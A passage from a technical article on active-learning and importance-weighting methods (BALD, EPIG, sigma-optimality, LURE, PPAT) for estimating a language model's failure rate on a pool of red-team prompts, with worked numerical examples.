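The variants give overlapping information, so the second removes only 1,096 units of variance, a quarter as much as the first. That is still almost 700 times what an unrelated prompt removes. An evaluator who always chose the prompt that removed the most variance would grade more than fifty variants before the first unrelated prompt. Grading similar prompts is an inefficient way to learn about the surrogate, but these variants make up 90% of the average being estimated.

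The numbers are deliberately extreme. If all the families in the pool had the same size, variances and correlations, both criteria would start by taking one prompt from each family. The criteria choose different prompts when families differ in size, which is probably the case when a red team writes hundreds of variants of whatever worked and a few prompts on everything else.

### Information about the rate itself

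The repair is to keep mutual information but change its object, from the surrogate's parameters to $R$. Since a Gaussian's entropy depends only on the logarithm of its variance, the information about $R$ is

$$I(R; y_S) = \frac12\log\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid y_S)} .$$

The numerator is the same for every choice of prompts, so maximising information about the failure rate minimises the posterior variance, which is the expected squared error of the estimate if the surrogate is right. In the example, a variant gives 0.55 nats about the surrogate and 0.46 about the failure rate. The unrelated prompt gives more about the surrogate, 0.80 nats, but only 0.0001 about the failure rate.

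Grading a prompt can't give more information about $R$ than about all the scores, because the scores determine $R$. A low BALD score is therefore a good reason to skip a prompt, but a high one is little help in deciding whether to grade it.

When labels are 0 or 1, the equivalence is no longer exact. The remaining variance then depends on the observed labels, and the prompt that gives the most information about the failure rate may not leave the smallest expected variance. An evaluator who wants a low MSE should minimise the expected variance directly.

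Many surrogates are classifiers with adjustable parameters $\theta$. When the uncertainty about $\theta$ is small, the variance of the failure rate is roughly $g^\top\Sigma_\theta\, g$, where $\Sigma_\theta$ is the posterior covariance of the parameters and $g$ lists how fast the predicted rate changes with each parameter. This variance depends only on the uncertainty along the direction $g$, but BatchBALD counts information about every direction in parameter space.

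*Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) similarly argues that, in classification, the expected excess error depends only on the parameter directions that move the boundaries between classes. Ranking candidates by that error can give a different order from ranking them by information about labels. But an evaluator needs more than a good classifier. If every prompt in a pool had a 3% chance of failure instead of 1%, the failure rate would triple, but a classifier that predicts the more likely outcome would still predict "no failure" for every prompt.

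### Active surveying

Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, brought this aim into active learning. They called the task of choosing points to label to estimate what proportion of a data set belongs to a given class "active surveying". They score a set of labels by the negative of the variance of the number of class members, given those labels. The objective does not include the surrogate's accuracy. They point out that a set of labels can be very good for estimating the proportion and still leave a model that is wrong about large parts of the data.

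If the evaluator has one label left to buy, the best choice under this objective takes four steps:

1. Assume that a candidate prompt fails, update the surrogate, and compute the variance of the number of failures in the pool.
2. Do the same on the assumption that it passes.
3. Average the two variances, weighted by the surrogate's current probability of each outcome.
4. Repeat for every candidate, and grade the one with the lowest average.

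Planning two labels ahead means repeating all of this for each hypothetical outcome. For a pool of 10,000 prompts, planning one label ahead takes about 20,000 updates, and planning two ahead takes about 400 million. Garnett and colleagues planned one label ahead in their survey experiments.

The first test used 250 random points in a square, where the class consisted of points near the four corners or the centre. Each method started from one labelled class member and chose ten more points, and the experiment was repeated 100 times. Uncertainty sampling, which labels the points whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, concentrated on the corners, while the surveying policy avoided them. Predictions in the corners were uncertain, but labels there revealed little about the rest of the square, much like the ten unrelated prompts.

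In a second experiment, Garnett and colleagues estimated what share of the 38,079 papers in a citation network had appeared at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. The true number was 2,198, just under 6%. They compared the surveying policy with uncertainty sampling and random selection, using 75 labels, which is not far from an evaluator's budget. They scored each method by the likelihood of the true share under its final estimate. All three performed similarly at first, but the surveying policy later did much better than the other two.

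This evidence is weaker than it looks. All three methods used the same classifier to turn labels into an estimate, and it predicted each paper's class from any labelled papers among its 50 nearest neighbours. After a random draw of 75 papers, about 91% of the network would have no labelled neighbours, and the classifier gave such papers a default chance of 10%. The estimate attributed to random selection was therefore mostly the default. The comparison left out the obvious alternative, the plain share of NIPS papers in the random sample, which is unbiased and has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

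### Sigma-optimality

Ma, Garnett and Schneider (2012), in *Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields*, worked out the survey objective for a particular Gaussian surrogate. It represents the data as a graph, in which stronger links join more similar items and linked items tend to have similar scores. Once some items have labels, the uncertainty about the rest has a covariance matrix $C$, and the variance of their total is the sum of all its entries, $\mathbf{1}^\top C\,\mathbf{1}$. In a 2013 paper, *Σ-Optimality for Active Learning on Gaussian Random Fields*, the same three researchers named the criterion that minimises this sum Σ-optimality, or sigma-optimality. The next item to label is the one that maximises

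$$\frac{\big(\sum_t C_{vt}\big)^2}{C_{vv}} ,$$

which is the earlier single-prompt formula without noise. After one large matrix inversion, scoring a candidate takes time proportional to the size of the pool.

The established alternative, V-optimality, minimises the sum of the separate variances, which lie on the diagonal of $C$. It squares each covariance before adding, whereas Σ-optimality adds before squaring. The order matters when one family of prompts is tightly correlated and another is large. For example, suppose 11 prompts have pairwise correlation 0.9 and 101 others have pairwise correlation 0.2, all with variance 1 and with the noise still at 0.5. Grading a prompt from the tight family lowers the sum of separate variances by 6.1, and grading one from the loose family lowers it by 3.3, so V-optimality picks from the tight family first. But the variance of the pool total falls by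 67 for the tight family and 294 for the loose one, because many weak correlations in the same direction add up.

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Sampling Theory of Graph Signals* (2015) connects these choices to the older theory of experimental design. A D-optimal design minimises the determinant of the estimates' covariance, and an A-optimal design minimises its trace (the sum along the diagonal). BatchBALD's log-determinant corresponds to D-optimality. Ma and colleagues objected in 2012 that log-determinants are sensitive to small eigenvalues, which correspond to combinations of scores that hardly vary.

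Changing the objective can lose BatchBALD's 63% guarantee, which depends on diminishing returns. Variance reduction does not always have diminishing returns under a Gaussian surrogate. For instance, a prompt that measures only how strict the grader is gives no information about the failure rate on its own, but its value rises once other labels are in because it helps to interpret them. Ma and colleagues proved that a prompt's value cannot rise this way in their graph model, where correlations are never negative and only shrink as labels arrive, so the 63% guarantee holds for Σ-optimality there.

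The experiments on Σ-optimality mostly measured classification accuracy. On one co-author network and two citation networks, with about 1,700 to 2,500 items each, they compared how accurately a classifier labelled the remaining items after up to 50 queries. Σ-optimality beat V-optimality, uncertainty sampling and random selection, especially over the first five to ten queries. On a small example graph, Σ-optimality selected the centres of clusters, while V-optimality selected outliers. The experiments also measured the error in estimated class proportions, which is what an evaluator would want to know. The paper reports that Σ-optimality beat V-optimality on this measure too, but omits the figures to save space.

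### Bayesian quadrature

Numerical analysts face the same problem when they need the average of a function that is slow to compute, such as the output of a long simulation. Bayesian quadrature models the function with a Gaussian surrogate, evaluates the function at a few points, and estimates the integral by its posterior mean. Replacing the integral with a sum over the pool gives the variance formula above.

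The method also gives the estimator to use with the chosen prompts. If all the prompts in the first example have the same predicted score beforehand, the best estimate from ten variants is 84.5% of their average score plus 15.5% of that prediction. The low variance applies to this weighted estimate, not to the raw share of failures among deliberately chosen prompts, which can be badly biased.

The weights can differ between prompts. If an evaluator knows how common each kind of prompt is in real use, they can replace the column of ones with a vector of frequencies, and the criterion then measures how informative the labels are about the reweighted rate. This works only if the surrogate can generalize from test prompts to ordinary ones.

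### Criteria that target predictions

Another response to BALD's weakness is to seek information about the surrogate's predictions. This idea goes back to *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (MacKay, 1992), which compared three kinds of information gain. Total information gain is about the parameters, and later became known as BALD. Mean marginal information gain is the average of the information gained about the prediction at each point of interest separately. Joint information gain is about all of those predictions together.

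*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) builds on MacKay's criticism of total information gain. Total information gain does not account for which inputs the model will have to handle, so the points that are most informative about the parameters may be the least relevant to the task. A larger pool makes this worse because it contains more unusual points, and BALD tends to pick them for their high uncertainty. An evaluator could therefore get a worse batch by adding prompts to the pool.

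Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, developed the averaged version under the name expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y;\,y_*\mid x, x_*)\big].$$

Here $x_*$ is a random input from the distribution of interest and $y_*$ is its label. The paper includes a proof that BALD can go arbitrarily wrong. In the proof, a Gaussian surrogate must predict a function on inputs between 0 and 1, but the labels come from the points $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, these points move so far apart that each label adds about 0.35 nats of new information, and the total goes to infinity. The points also move so far from the region of interest that the information about the function there goes to zero.

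In a simulated classification task with a pool of 100,000 points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random selection over 100 runs, while EPIG performed well. On three standard data sets with 300 labels, EPIG matched or beat BALD. It also beat BALD on three versions of MNIST, most clearly when only the 1s and 7s mattered and the pool contained all ten digits. These experiments all measured the accuracy of small classifiers, and none involved a language model or estimated a rate.

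Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the target inputs need no labels. A company could therefore use private customer prompts to define the target without sending them to graders.

Kirsch and Gal's BatchEvaluationBALD uses the joint version. It takes a batch's ordinary BatchBALD score and subtracts the score the batch would have if the evaluation set were already labeled. The pool can serve as the evaluation set, with a second model trained on it using the surrogate's predictions in place of real labels. Points score highly if their labels are uncertain now but would be easy to predict after seeing the rest of the pool. In at least five runs on MNIST with duplicated images, this method produced a more accurate classifier than BatchBALD.

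How each criterion combines the predictions determines whether it suits estimating a failure rate. The table gives scores, in nats, for single prompts from the two example pools. The EPIG and BatchEvaluationBALD scores use a fresh run of the prompts in the pool as the target.

| Criterion | One of 90 variants | Unrelated prompt | Tight family of 11 | Loose family of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
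| BatchEvaluationBALD | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| EPIG | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Information about the rate | 0.46 | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.071 |

In the first pool, BatchEvaluationBALD makes the same mistake as BALD. The unrelated prompt is part of the pool, and its label is highly informative about its own next run. A joint criterion counts that information in full, although it concerns only one prompt in a hundred. If labels for the whole pool would settle the parameters, the second BatchBALD score is zero and the criterion reduces to BatchBALD. According to Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, MacKay dismissed joint information gain because it can coincide with total information gain. They think this was premature, since joint information gain takes less computation than EPIG for choosing batches.

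EPIG gets the first choice right because it divides the unrelated prompt's contribution by the size of the pool. It gets the second one wrong for the same reason as V-optimality. It adds up information about separate predictions, so it gives little weight to many weak correlations, which matter more when the predictions are averaged. EPIG is a sensible criterion for training the surrogate, but an evaluator with a Gaussian surrogate can compute the variance of the rate directly, with less effort.

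### When the correlations are wrong

All of these criteria rely on the surrogate's correlations. MacKay acknowledged in 1992 that his three criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and called this possibly their main weakness. The assumption matters more when estimating a failure rate than when training a classifier, because the evaluator uses the correlations twice, first to choose the prompts and then to extend their results to the ungraded ones.

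In a hypothetical version of the earlier example, the surrogate groups the 90 variants by wording. They all use the same role-play template, but 45 ask for malware and 45 ask for help with fraud. The actual correlation between scores is 0.9 within each half and zero between the halves. The surrogate assigns a correlation of 0.9 to every pair, so all 90 prompts tie, and software that breaks ties by file order might select ten malware prompts. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated pool average, again assuming that every prompt has the same predicted score beforehand.

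| Ten prompts and estimate | Surrogate is right | Two unrelated halves |
|---|---|---|
| First ten variants in the file, surrogate's estimate | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Ten random variants, surrogate's estimate | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ten random prompts from the whole pool, plain average | 0.29 | 0.34 |

With the correct surrogate, deliberate selection gives an error of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the simple random sample. With the wrong surrogate, the error after grading the first ten variants is 0.61, the same as after grading none. The labels improve the estimate for malware, but the surrogate also applies them to fraud, where they are irrelevant, and the resulting error cancels the improvement.

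The evaluator would also get no warning, because the reported standard error would be 0.22 in both cases. The posterior variance depends on $K$ and the choice of prompts, not on the labels. In practice people fit the correlations to data, so surprising labels have some influence on the standard error. But a few hundred labels can determine the correlations only roughly, and the formula treats the fitted values as exact. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that EPIG, when used with Gaussian surrogates, selects points to reduce predictive uncertainty without accounting for whether they help to learn the surrogate's settings, such as how quickly correlation fades with distance.

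If all ten prompts are about malware, we can't learn from them that fraud prompts behave differently. Ten variants chosen at random would almost certainly include both kinds. Choosing at random among prompts that the surrogate scores equally loses nothing if the surrogate's correlations are right.

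## How can deliberately chosen prompts still give an unbiased rate?

An evaluator can favour some prompts over others and still get an unbiased estimate if every prompt in the pool has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The evaluator then weights each label to correct for its prompt's chance of selection.

Suppose the pool of 10,000 prompts with 200 failures contains 1,000 role-play jailbreaks, of which 110 fail, and 9,000 direct requests, of which 90 fail. A surrogate correctly predicts failure rates of 11% and 1% for the two groups. An evaluator with a budget of 200 prompts wants to see plenty of failures, so they draw 100 at random from each group. On average, the sample contains 11 failures from the role-play jailbreaks and one from the direct requests. That is a failure rate of 6%, three times the true rate of 2%.

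### Weighting by inclusion probability

Each role-play prompt had a 1 in 10 chance of entering the sample, so each one drawn stands for ten prompts in the pool. Each direct request had a 1 in 90 chance and stands for 90. The 11 role-play failures and 1 direct-request failure in the sample therefore count as $11 \times 10 + 1 \times 90 = 200$ failures, which gives the correct rate of 2%.

Survey statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952. Write $\pi_i$ for the inclusion probability of prompt $i$ and $S$ for the sample. The estimate is

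$$\hat R_{\mathrm{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Prompt $i$ appears in the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and adds $y_i/\pi_i$ when it does, so its average contribution is $y_i$. Adding these averages over all prompts and dividing by $N$ gives exactly $R$. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the surrogate is inaccurate, though a poor surrogate can make it less precise.

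The argument requires every $\pi_i$ to be above zero, which rules out a deterministic batch. If an evaluator always takes the 200 highest-scoring prompts, those prompts have an inclusion probability of 1 and the other 9,800 have a probability of 0. Suppose the 200 are all role-play prompts and 22 of them fail. The unweighted failure rate is 11%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is $22/10{,}000$, or 0.22%, as though every ungraded prompt had passed. Reweighting those 200 labels cannot show how often the direct requests fail. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the shortfall is always the ignored points' contribution to the pool average, which here is 178 failures in 10,000 prompts.

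An evaluator can add the missing randomness to a method such as BALD in two ways. One is to draw prompts with probabilities that rise with their scores, as PowerBALD does. The other, called epsilon-greedy selection, is to take the top-scoring prompt most of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise.

### LURE

Inclusion probabilities are easy to calculate if the evaluator fixes them before grading anything. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) uses Poisson sampling, in which a separate weighted coin toss decides whether each item enters the sample. If the evaluator instead updates the surrogate after every label, a prompt's inclusion probability is hard to calculate because it depends on what the surrogate would have predicted after every other possible sequence of draws, including draws of prompts whose labels nobody knows.

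Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the probabilities of the draws that actually happened. Suppose that the evaluator has graded $m-1$ prompts and now draws prompt $i_m$, which had probability $q_m$ among those remaining. The earlier labels are known exactly, and $y_{i_m}/q_m$ is an unbiased estimate of the number of failures among the ungraded prompts. Together they give an unbiased estimate of the rate at every step:

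$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{t<m} y_{i_t} + \frac{y_{i_m}}{q_m}\Big).$$

The simple average of $a_1,\dots,a_n$ is therefore unbiased too, but it gives more weight to early draws. If the evaluator graded a whole pool of 100 prompts in random order, the first label would count 1.99 times and the last 0.01 times, although every label is known and they should all count equally. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, corrects this by giving later steps more weight in the average. Collecting the terms for each label gives

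$$\hat R_{\mathrm{LURE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m\, y_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

At draw $m$, $N-m+1$ prompts are left, so a uniform draw would pick each with probability $1/(N-m+1)$. The fraction inside the brackets is that uniform probability divided by the actual one. If the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If they are equal at every draw, LURE reduces to the ordinary share of failures. If a prompt had more than its uniform probability, the bracket is negative and the weight falls below 1. The factor $(N-n)/(N-m)$ shrinks the correction when the budget covers much of the pool, and removes it when $n = N$. Each $v_m$ has an average value of 1.

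The table shows the weight of the first prompt drawn from a pool of 10,000 with a budget of 100, and how far the estimate moves if that prompt fails.

| Probability relative to a uniform draw | Weight | Effect of one failure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 times | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| One half | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| One tenth | 9.91 | 9.9 |
| One hundredth | 99.02 | 99 |

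Epsilon-greedy selection is an inefficient way to estimate a failure rate. If the evaluator takes the top scorer 90% of the time and a random prompt otherwise, a top scorer gets a weight of about 0.01. It then adds $0.01/100 = 1/N$ to the estimate if the model fails on it, so it represents only itself. The ten or so random prompts get weights of nearly 10 and represent the rest of the pool. At a failure rate of 2%, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of ten.

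### How a small probability becomes a large error

The last row of the table shows the main danger of LURE. The surrogate gave a prompt a hundredth of the probability it would have under uniform sampling, but the evaluator drew it and the model failed. That single label raises the estimate by 0.99, so an evaluator testing a model with a 2% failure rate would report at least 99%.

LURE is still unbiased because such draws are rare. Suppose 100 of the 200 failures in the pool are on prompts like this, perhaps because they use an attack absent from the surrogate's training data. About one run in a hundred draws one of them, and its estimate is 99 points too high. The other 99 runs miss them all and give estimates that are one point too low on average. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but an evaluator runs the test only once and will most likely report a believable figure of around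 1%. These prompts alone contribute a standard error of about 10 points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample of 100.

Mixing in some uniform sampling limits how far one failure can move the estimate. If the evaluator spreads 10% of the probability at each draw evenly over the remaining prompts, each prompt has at least a tenth of its uniform probability. No weight can then exceed 10, so one failure can move the estimate by at most 10 points. In the example, the neglected prompts now have weights of about 9.1 and appear in roughly one run in ten, and their contribution to the standard error falls from 10 points to 3. The drawback is small, since the favoured prompts lose at most a tenth of their probability. But 3 points is still twice the error of simple random sampling, so mixing is not enough when the surrogate has missed half the failures.

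### Which prompts to favour

Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE has no error if each prompt's probability is proportional to its loss, the penalty the evaluator averages. For a failure rate, the loss is the label. In the pool with 200 failures, the evaluator would draw only from those 200, each with probability $1/200$. After one draw, the weight is $200/10{,}000$, or 0.02, and the estimate is exactly 2%. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing all the failures in advance.

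Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, replaced the unknown loss with a surrogate's prediction of it. They wrote that sampling in proportion to the expected loss is the best anyone can do. With 0-or-1 labels, the expected loss is the predicted probability of failure $p_i$, so a prompt with an 11% chance of failure would be 11 times as likely to be sampled as one with a 1% chance.

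This rule is not the best one when outcomes are uncertain. If the sample is small relative to the pool and the evaluator uses the same probabilities $q_i$ at every draw, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{q_i} - R^2\right].$$

The first term in the brackets equals $R$ both for uniform sampling, where $q_i = 1/N$, and for sampling in proportion to predicted failure probability, where $q_i = p_i/(NR)$. The evaluator therefore gains nothing over simple random sampling by favouring prompts that are likely to fail, even if the predicted probabilities are perfectly accurate. The sample contains more failures, but an occasional failure on a prompt that was unlikely to fail gets a large weight, and the two effects cancel exactly.

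Minimising the sum subject to $\sum_i q_i = 1$ gives $q_i \propto \sqrt{p_i}$. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule. The variance depends on the squared loss, so the surrogate should predict the squared loss and the evaluator should sample in proportion to the square root of that prediction. A 0-or-1 label equals its own square, so in this case the rule reduces to sampling in proportion to the square root of the failure probability.

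In the example pool, each role-play prompt should therefore be 3.3 times as likely to be sampled as each direct request. The first term in the brackets then falls from 0.0200 to 0.0152. With 200 labels, the standard error is 0.86 percentage points instead of 0.99, the same improvement as labelling 65 more random prompts would give. The square-root rule is also safer than the proportional rule if the surrogate is wrong. If the surrogate swapped the two groups, the square-root rule would have twice the variance of simple random sampling, and the proportional rule would have six times the variance.

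### Results on image classifiers

To test whether LURE removes the bias, Farquhar and colleagues estimated the error of models with fixed parameters, which is the same task as evaluation. One test used 101 points around a curve, five of them in an outlying cluster, and a selection rule that favoured points far from those already chosen. Over 1,000 runs, LURE removed the bias of the unweighted average but had higher variance, because distance from earlier points poorly predicts where the errors are.

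They also evaluated neural networks on handwritten digits, with unequal classes and some wrong labels, drawing images at random with probabilities based on BALD scores. The unweighted average overestimated the error because the selected images were harder than usual. LURE removed this bias and had slightly lower variance. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the unweighted average had little bias, and every estimator had high variance.

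Active learning researchers mostly ignore this bias. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 highly cited papers that apply active learning to images and found that only two mentioned it and none corrected it. They also found that ignoring it can be harmless in training, because a neural network tends to look better on its training data than it really is, and selecting difficult examples makes it look worse. Correcting the bias made their neural networks slightly worse. An evaluator has no such error to offset the bias, because the model's parameters don't change during the test.

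Kossen and colleagues used LURE to reduce the number of labels needed for evaluation. They tested image classifiers on 1,000 randomly drawn test sets of 1,000 images each, with a group of similar networks as the surrogate. To reach the same median squared error as random sampling, LURE needed about a quarter as many labels on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

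Most of these experiments measured cross-entropy, a penalty that becomes very large when a model is confident and wrong. A few images can account for much of the total, so finding them helps a lot. In a 0-or-1 failure rate, every failure counts the same. Still, Kossen and colleagues report a similar saving for accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the rule that should give no advantage in mean squared error when the surrogate's probabilities are right. This may be because they kept every sampling probability above a fifth of its uniform value, which brings the rule closer to the square-root rule, and because they reported medians, which an occasional huge error barely affects.

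The choice of surrogate mattered. In a harder test, with only 250 training images, Kossen and colleagues first used the classifier's own uncertainty to choose test images. For a standard neural network on Fashion-MNIST, this did worse than random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler model, gave the best results of the surrogates they tried, probably because it made different mistakes from the network. An evaluator who uses a language model to predict its own failures could run into the same problem, since a model that is confidently wrong about a prompt may also fail to predict that mistake. Liu and colleagues have since tried versions of LURE on language models.

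BALD scores did worse than plain predictive entropy as sampling probabilities because they can be very low for prompts that often fail. Prompt A in the earlier example fails half the time but has a BALD score of zero. When sampling almost never draws such prompts, the estimator has to give each one it does draw a very large weight.

### Filling in the ungraded prompts

An evaluator can avoid large weights altogether by estimating the rate from the surrogate's predictions. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, train a surrogate on the labels collected so far, predict the loss of every item in the pool, and average the predictions. For a failure rate, the estimate is

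$$\hat R_{\mathrm{ASE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i ,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the final predicted probability that prompt $i$ fails. The posterior mean in Bayesian quadrature is an estimate of the same kind. The formula contains no inclusion probabilities, so the evaluator can choose prompts in any way, including deterministically. The estimate is biased whenever the surrogate's errors don't average out over the pool, and more labels reduce the bias only if they improve the surrogate.

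In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues broke down the error by source. The limited size of the pool accounted for 0.00013% of the error, and the limits of the surrogate's design accounted for 0.031%. Nearly all the rest came from training the surrogate on too little relevant data.

They choose labels with a criterion called expected weighted disagreement, or XWED, which multiplies each outcome's term in the BALD formula by the loss of that outcome. With 0-or-1 labels, only the failure term remains:

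$$\mathrm{XWED}(x) = -\,p\log p + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta\log p_\theta\big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the failure probability under one setting of the parameters and $p$ is the average over settings. Suppose two equally plausible settings predict 1% and 3% for one prompt, and 97% and 99% for another. BALD scores both prompts at 0.0038 bits. XWED gives the first almost the same score but gives the second only 0.00007. That is a strange preference for estimating a rate, because an error of one point in either prediction shifts the pool average equally. XWED also ignores how many other prompts a label is informative about, which made the difference between a useful and a useless label in the Gaussian examples.

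The surrogate estimate nevertheless worked well in the main experiment, which resembles the arrival of a new kind of attack. Kossen and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 2,000 images with no sevens, then estimated its loss on a pool of 60,000 images that included sevens. Over 100 runs, the surrogate estimate with XWED had a lower mean squared error than LURE or random sampling. XWED selected mostly sevens at first, then moved on to other digits once the surrogate could predict the loss on sevens. LURE has to keep drawing the items with the highest expected loss, even after the surrogate has learned about them. LURE's error also spiked in some runs when an ambiguous or mislabelled image had a large weight. LURE no longer beat random sampling when it used BALD or XWED scores to draw images instead.

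In a second experiment, they evaluated classifiers on pools of 2,000 images with up to 50 labels. The surrogate estimate beat LURE without using any test labels, because the surrogate had already learned from 40,000 training images of the same kind. The methods ranked the same way when estimating accuracy, with error rates between about 7% and 27%. But when they kept the surrogate fixed in the experiment with missing sevens, neither method beat random sampling. An evaluator whose surrogate comes from last year's model similarly has to retrain it on new labels before relying on its average.

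Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found a much larger failure on a dataset of biological networks, where the median squared error of the surrogate estimate was nearly 80 times that of random sampling. That result used 500 labels and a simple linear surrogate. The same method beat random sampling when the surrogate was a random forest. An evaluator would find it hard to tell whether the surrogate estimate was better or worse than random sampling, because it has no valid confidence interval without further assumptions about the surrogate.

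### Correcting with a proxy

Prediction-Powered Active Testing, or PPAT, uses predictions for the whole pool but keeps the weighted labels. It needs a proxy that cheaply predicts a label $\tilde y_i$ for every prompt, such as an older model's result on the same prompt. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy's failure rate over the pool, which the evaluator can compute exactly. The estimate is

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{PPAT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m\Big[y_{i_m} - \lambda\big(\tilde y_{i_m} - \tilde R\big)\Big],$$

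where $v_m$ is the LURE weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that the weighted failure rate in the sample is 3%, and that the proxy predicts failure for 5% of the weighted sample but only 4% of the pool. The sample seems to contain slightly too many difficult prompts. With $\lambda = 1$ and weights that average 1, the estimate comes down by one point to 2%.

The correction averages to zero over the pool, so for any fixed $\lambda$ it adds no bias, even if the proxy is useless, but a poor proxy can increase the variance. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction, the best $\lambda$ multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$. When the estimate and the correction have similar variances, $\lambda = 1$ reduces the variance if $\rho$ is above one half, and $\lambda = 0.5$ reduces it if $\rho$ is above one quarter. The evaluator can also estimate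 $\lambda$ from the labels as they arrive, which introduces some bias that disappears as the number of labels grows.

PPAT also changes which prompts are worth drawing. The probability of each prompt is proportional to the root-mean-square size of the term in brackets, as predicted by the surrogate:

$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\,p_i(1-c_i)^2 + (1-p_i)\,c_i^2\,}, \qquad c_i = \lambda(\tilde y_i - \tilde R).$$

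With $\lambda = 1$ and a proxy failure rate of 4%, a prompt scores 0.22 if the proxy predicts that it will fail and the surrogate gives it a 95% chance of failing. The square-root rule for LURE would give it 0.97. The score is lower here because the proxy has already accounted for that failure, so confirming it adds little information. If the surrogate gives the same prompt only a 50% chance of failing, the score rises to 0.68. As with LURE, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix in a little uniform sampling so that no probability is close to zero.

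PPAT was tested on four tables of numerical data and several sets of images, with 500 labels and 1,000 runs per experiment. It had a lower median squared error than random sampling, LURE and the surrogate estimate in nearly every comparison. The surrogate estimate sometimes had a lower error at very small budgets, and on one image set PPAT with $\lambda = 1$ only matched random sampling. The table gives results for the biological networks and CIFAR-10. The target for interval coverage is 90%.

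| Method | Median squared error, biological networks | Median squared error, CIFAR-10 | Interval coverage, biological networks | Interval coverage, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.00041 | 0.0013 | – | – |
| Surrogate estimate | 0.032 | 0.0026 | none available | none available |
| LURE | 0.000014 | 0.0025 | 89% | 68% |
| PPAT, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.000004 | 0.00017 | 90% | 90% |
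| PPAT, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.000011 | 0.00010 | 89% | 90% |

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that LURE did worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10, whereas Kossen and colleagues had found that it needed only a quarter as many labels. The two groups used different classifiers and surrogates, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suspect that their surrogates predicted the losses poorly. LURE's intervals on CIFAR-10 were also much too narrow, so an evaluator would have been too confident in an inaccurate rate. The intervals assume that the estimate is approximately normally distributed, which requires more labels when a few large weights dominate.

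Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also applied the proxy correction to simple random samples. On the datasets they checked, this beat both uncorrected random sampling and LURE, but not full PPAT. An evaluator with a good proxy can therefore get part of the benefit without deliberately choosing prompts. All these experiments measured squared error or cross-entropy, and none tested a language model or a rare 0-or-1 failure.

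### Using a diverse batch

BatchBALD builds its batch by always adding the prompt that gives the highest joint score, so most prompts have no chance of selection. The random sampling inside its calculations may change the batch a little from run to run, but nobody knows the resulting selection probabilities. An evaluator therefore can't use Horvitz–Thompson weighting, LURE or PPAT, and has to use the surrogate to predict results for the ungraded prompts and accept any bias in those predictions.

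PowerBALD allows an unbiased estimate because it draws prompts one after another with known probabilities. An evaluator could randomise BatchBALD in the same way, by drawing each new prompt with a probability proportional to the information it would add to the batch, mixed with some uniform sampling. LURE permits this, since the probabilities may depend on earlier draws. But these probabilities would be poor for estimating a rate, because once the batch contains one variant of an attack, the other variants add little information and become unlikely to be drawn. If there are 500 variants and the model fails on many of them, the few that are drawn have large weights.

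It is usually simpler to split the budget. The evaluator could use a diverse batch of 50 prompts to train the surrogate, then draw 150 at random from the remaining 9,950. The labels in the batch count only for themselves, and the random sample represents everything else:

$$\hat R = \frac{(\text{failures in the batch}) + 9{,}950 \times (\text{share of failures in the random sample})}{10{,}000}.$$

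This estimate is unbiased however the evaluator chose the batch. Its standard error is about 15% higher than with 200 random prompts, because only 150 labels represent the rest of the pool. Using the newly trained surrogate as the proxy can offset this increase, but only if its predictions have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the actual labels. In the pool of role-play prompts and direct requests, even a surrogate that predicted each group's exact failure rate would have a correlation of only 0.21, so the evaluator would do better to draw all 200 prompts at random.

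## When does spreading the sample out make the estimate more precise?

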